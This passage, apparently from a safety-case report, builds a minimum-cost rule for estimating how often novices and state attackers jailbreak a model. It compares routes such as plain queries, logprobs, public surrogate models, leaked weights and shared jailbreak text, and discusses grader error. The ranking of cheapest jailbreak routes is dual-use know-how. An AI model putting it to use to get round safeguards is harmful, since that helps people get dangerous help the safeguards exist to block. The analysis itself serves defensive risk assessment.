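Attackers' habits also depend on the system they face. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, partly on the grounds that outsiders can't query them. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, which anyone can query. A jailbreaker also doesn't need to compute gradients if a researcher has already done so and posted the resulting text.

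Another argument for discounting is that a weakness in the model may not be a weakness in the system. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues observe in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most research on these attacks studies a neural network alone. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which early layers block attacks that depend on sending many queries, and few items reach the deep-learning layer. The system also combines results from several layers and delays its verdict, so an attacker gets little useful feedback. This possible gap between model and system is a good reason to measure attacks on the whole system, but a developer that has done so doesn't need a further discount.

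If a developer counted every attack that works with the weights in full, as if any customer could run it, no model with dangerous capabilities and removable refusals could pass, even with better classifiers, faster patching and stricter bans. The developer would lose a useful product and its reason to improve those safeguards.

### A minimum-cost rule

The rule that follows is this report's own analysis. It treats access as something an attacker pays for. In any given state of the world, the attacker's cost is

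E(s) = min over j of [A_j(s) + K_j(s)]

where s is the state, such as whether the weights have leaked, and j is a route of attack. A_j is the cost of getting the access that route needs, and K_j is the cost of carrying out the attack with that access. The expected risk is

R = Σ P(s) × R(E(s))

summed over the possible states, where P(s) is the probability of each.

Estimates of an attack's difficulty have to include people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Ranking these two teams by days instead of queries could have reversed their order.

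The earlier worked example had ten attempts a year, a 10% chance of success, 20 days of requests and an average patience of 60 days, so expected successes per year are e^(−(20 + E)/60). Suppose the routes cost the following:

| Route | Days to get access | Days to attack with that access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Logprobs, if the API offers them | 0 | 12 | 12 |
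| A public surrogate model | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| The model's own weights, if they have leaked | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without a leak, a novice has no realistic way to get the weights, so that route's cost is effectively infinite.

| Situation | Cheapest route | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| The API offers logprobs | Logprobs, 12 days | 0.59 |
| The developer withdraws logprobs | Surrogate, 25 days | 0.47 |
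| The same, but the safety case ignores the surrogate | Queries, 40 days | 0.37 |
| The weights leak at the start of the year | Weights, 2 days | 0.69 |
| Logprobs withdrawn, with a 5% chance of that leak | Surrogate, or weights after a leak | 0.48 |

Withdrawing logprobs prevents about 0.11 successful attacks per year. A developer that left the surrogate out of its estimate would claim to prevent twice as many. It might then spend a year making query attacks take 80 days instead of 40, which would achieve nothing because attackers would still use the surrogate. Making its classifiers less like any public model would help more, up to the point where queries alone become the easiest route.

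The surrogate counts in full because nothing stops novices from downloading it, although few would think of using one. The attack on the weights counts only in the 5% of cases where the weights leak, which raises the estimate from 0.47 to 0.48. If the developer's threshold is 0.5, counting the weights attack as if everyone could run it would give 0.69 and block the release. Ignoring the weights attack would be nearly right in this example, but not for a system with much stronger safeguards.

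The 5% is the probability of a leak, so a developer should apply it once rather than to each attack. If the red team found three attacks that need the weights, giving each a 5% chance and adding them up would suggest a 15% risk. The chance of a leak is still 5%, and after one, an attacker would use whichever of the three was easiest. A developer whose red team found no such attack might make the opposite mistake and put the risk from a leak at zero. Clymer and colleagues come close to this when they argue that safeguards will stay in place because no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them.

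### Why averaging the routes misleads

Averaging attacks of different difficulty can understate the risk. Suppose a developer has three attacks that take 12, 25 and 40 days when the developer offers logprobs. The correct figure is 0.59 expected successes. Using the average time of about 26 days gives 0.47, and averaging the risks instead gives 0.48.

Averaging also rewards a developer for finding attacks that don't matter. Suppose the red team discovers another route that takes 400 days. No attacker is worse off, but the average rises to 119 days and the estimated risk falls to 0.10. If the estimate instead uses only the route that takes the fewest days, a new route can never lower the estimated risk.

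A safety case should average over things an attacker can't choose, such as luck or whether the weights have leaked, but not over things the attacker can choose, such as which attack to use.

### Cases that strain the rule

#### Attackers who don't know the cheapest route

The rule assumes that attackers know their options, and the leaderboard results suggest that this knowledge matters a lot. On Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found that 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search but knew which techniques to leave out.

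If only a fifth of novices know about the surrogate and the rest use queries, expected successes fall from 0.47 to 0.39. A developer could defend the lower figure with evidence about what novices know, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge have value because such attackers are more common. But the developer would be relying on a secret that fails Kerckhoffs's test, because it can't restore the public's ignorance once someone writes a guide. So the lower figure should apply only to the case where no guide exists.

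#### A published attack

The figure of 25 days for the surrogate is based on every novice doing the work alone. If one person shares the finished text, everyone else might need only a day to find it, which would raise expected successes to 0.70. Publication is therefore another possible case, and the developer has to estimate its probability by considering everyone who might search for an attack and share it.

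How long the state lasts matters as much as how likely it is. If the developer sees the text and patches it within a day, a novice may get only a few useful answers. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a finished jailbreak circulates privately all year without the developer noticing. With the 5% chance of a leak, and assuming that the two never happen together, the estimate is

0.05 × 0.69 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.51

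That is just over the 0.5 threshold. In this example, the developer would do more good by looking for jailbreaks in private channels than by reducing the chance of a leak, because the circulating jailbreak adds twice as much risk.

#### Failures that go together

Developers don't know exactly how long each route takes, and the errors in their estimates may be related. Suppose two routes each take either 10 or 70 days, with equal probability. Each takes 40 days on average, and using that average gives 0.37 expected successes.

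| How the two costs are related | Chance that at least one route takes 10 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 50% | 0.41 |
| Independent | 75% | 0.51 |

Both figures are higher than 0.37, so the developer should work out the easiest route for each possible combination of difficulties before averaging. Independent routes are worse for the developer here because they give attackers two chances to find an easy one. Independence helps the developer when an attacker has to beat every one of several classifier layers.

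In experiments by Che and colleagues, three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked, so a model that is weak against one attack is often weak against others. Many routes are therefore nearer the first row. But the fine-tuning attacks behaved differently from the rest, so good results against queries are weak evidence of what would happen after a leak.

#### State-backed attackers

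A state has different costs and far more patience. If a state's team were willing to spend 1,000 days on average, safeguards that take 25 days to evade would make only about 2.5% of attempts fail. Against such attackers, the safety case has to rely on something other than evasion time, such as evidence that the model adds little to what the state can already do.

The rule must also include the effort a state would need to steal the weights. Theft might take 200 days, so a state that only wanted 60 answers would do better to use a surrogate, which takes 25. But a state might steal the weights for other reasons, such as copying the technology, and could then misuse the model with almost no further effort. A developer that considered only the easiest route to a jailbreak would miss this, so it needs to estimate the probability of theft separately for each kind of attacker.

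#### Other companies' models

Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model can switch to another. If a rival's equally useful model takes 12 days to jailbreak, novices will use that one, and releasing a model that takes 25 days adds nothing to the 0.59 successes already expected. If the rival then improves its safeguards so that a jailbreak takes 60 days, expected successes without the release would be 0.26, and the release would add 0.21. A developer whose safety case relies on a rival's weaker safeguards therefore has to recalculate whenever the rival improves them.

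### What to record for each attack

A safety case can apply the rule only if it describes each attack in enough detail for a reader to work out what resources the attack would require from a different attacker or under different circumstances.

| What to record | Entry for the surrogate attack in the example |
|---|---|
| Access needed to find it | The weights of a public model, and a few queries to the target |
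| Access needed to use it | Queries |
| Cost of getting the access | 5 days to rent and set up computers |
| Cost of the attack with that access | 20 days to find, and a day or less to reuse |
| Where it works | Each product, host and customer setting tested |
| Result | Share of the 60 requests answered, how capable the model remained, and the grader's error rate |
| Advantages the testers had | For example, accounts exempt from bans |
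| States that change the cost, with probabilities | A finished version circulates all year: 10% |
| Related attacks | Others that tend to succeed or fail with it |
| What would make the entry out of date | A patch, a new version of the target or a better public model |

Settings that customers control are easy to overlook. Timm and colleagues ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and describe this as a conservative choice. It does avoid exaggerating a model's weaknesses, but it makes a safety case less conservative, because an attacker who can choose a lower level will do so.

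Grader errors can also change a conclusion. The automated graders in the same study missed 23.6% of the jailbreak attempts that human reviewers judged successful, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the study's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The errors are probably less common for the clearest jailbreaks, but a developer that reports finding none should say how many its graders might have missed.
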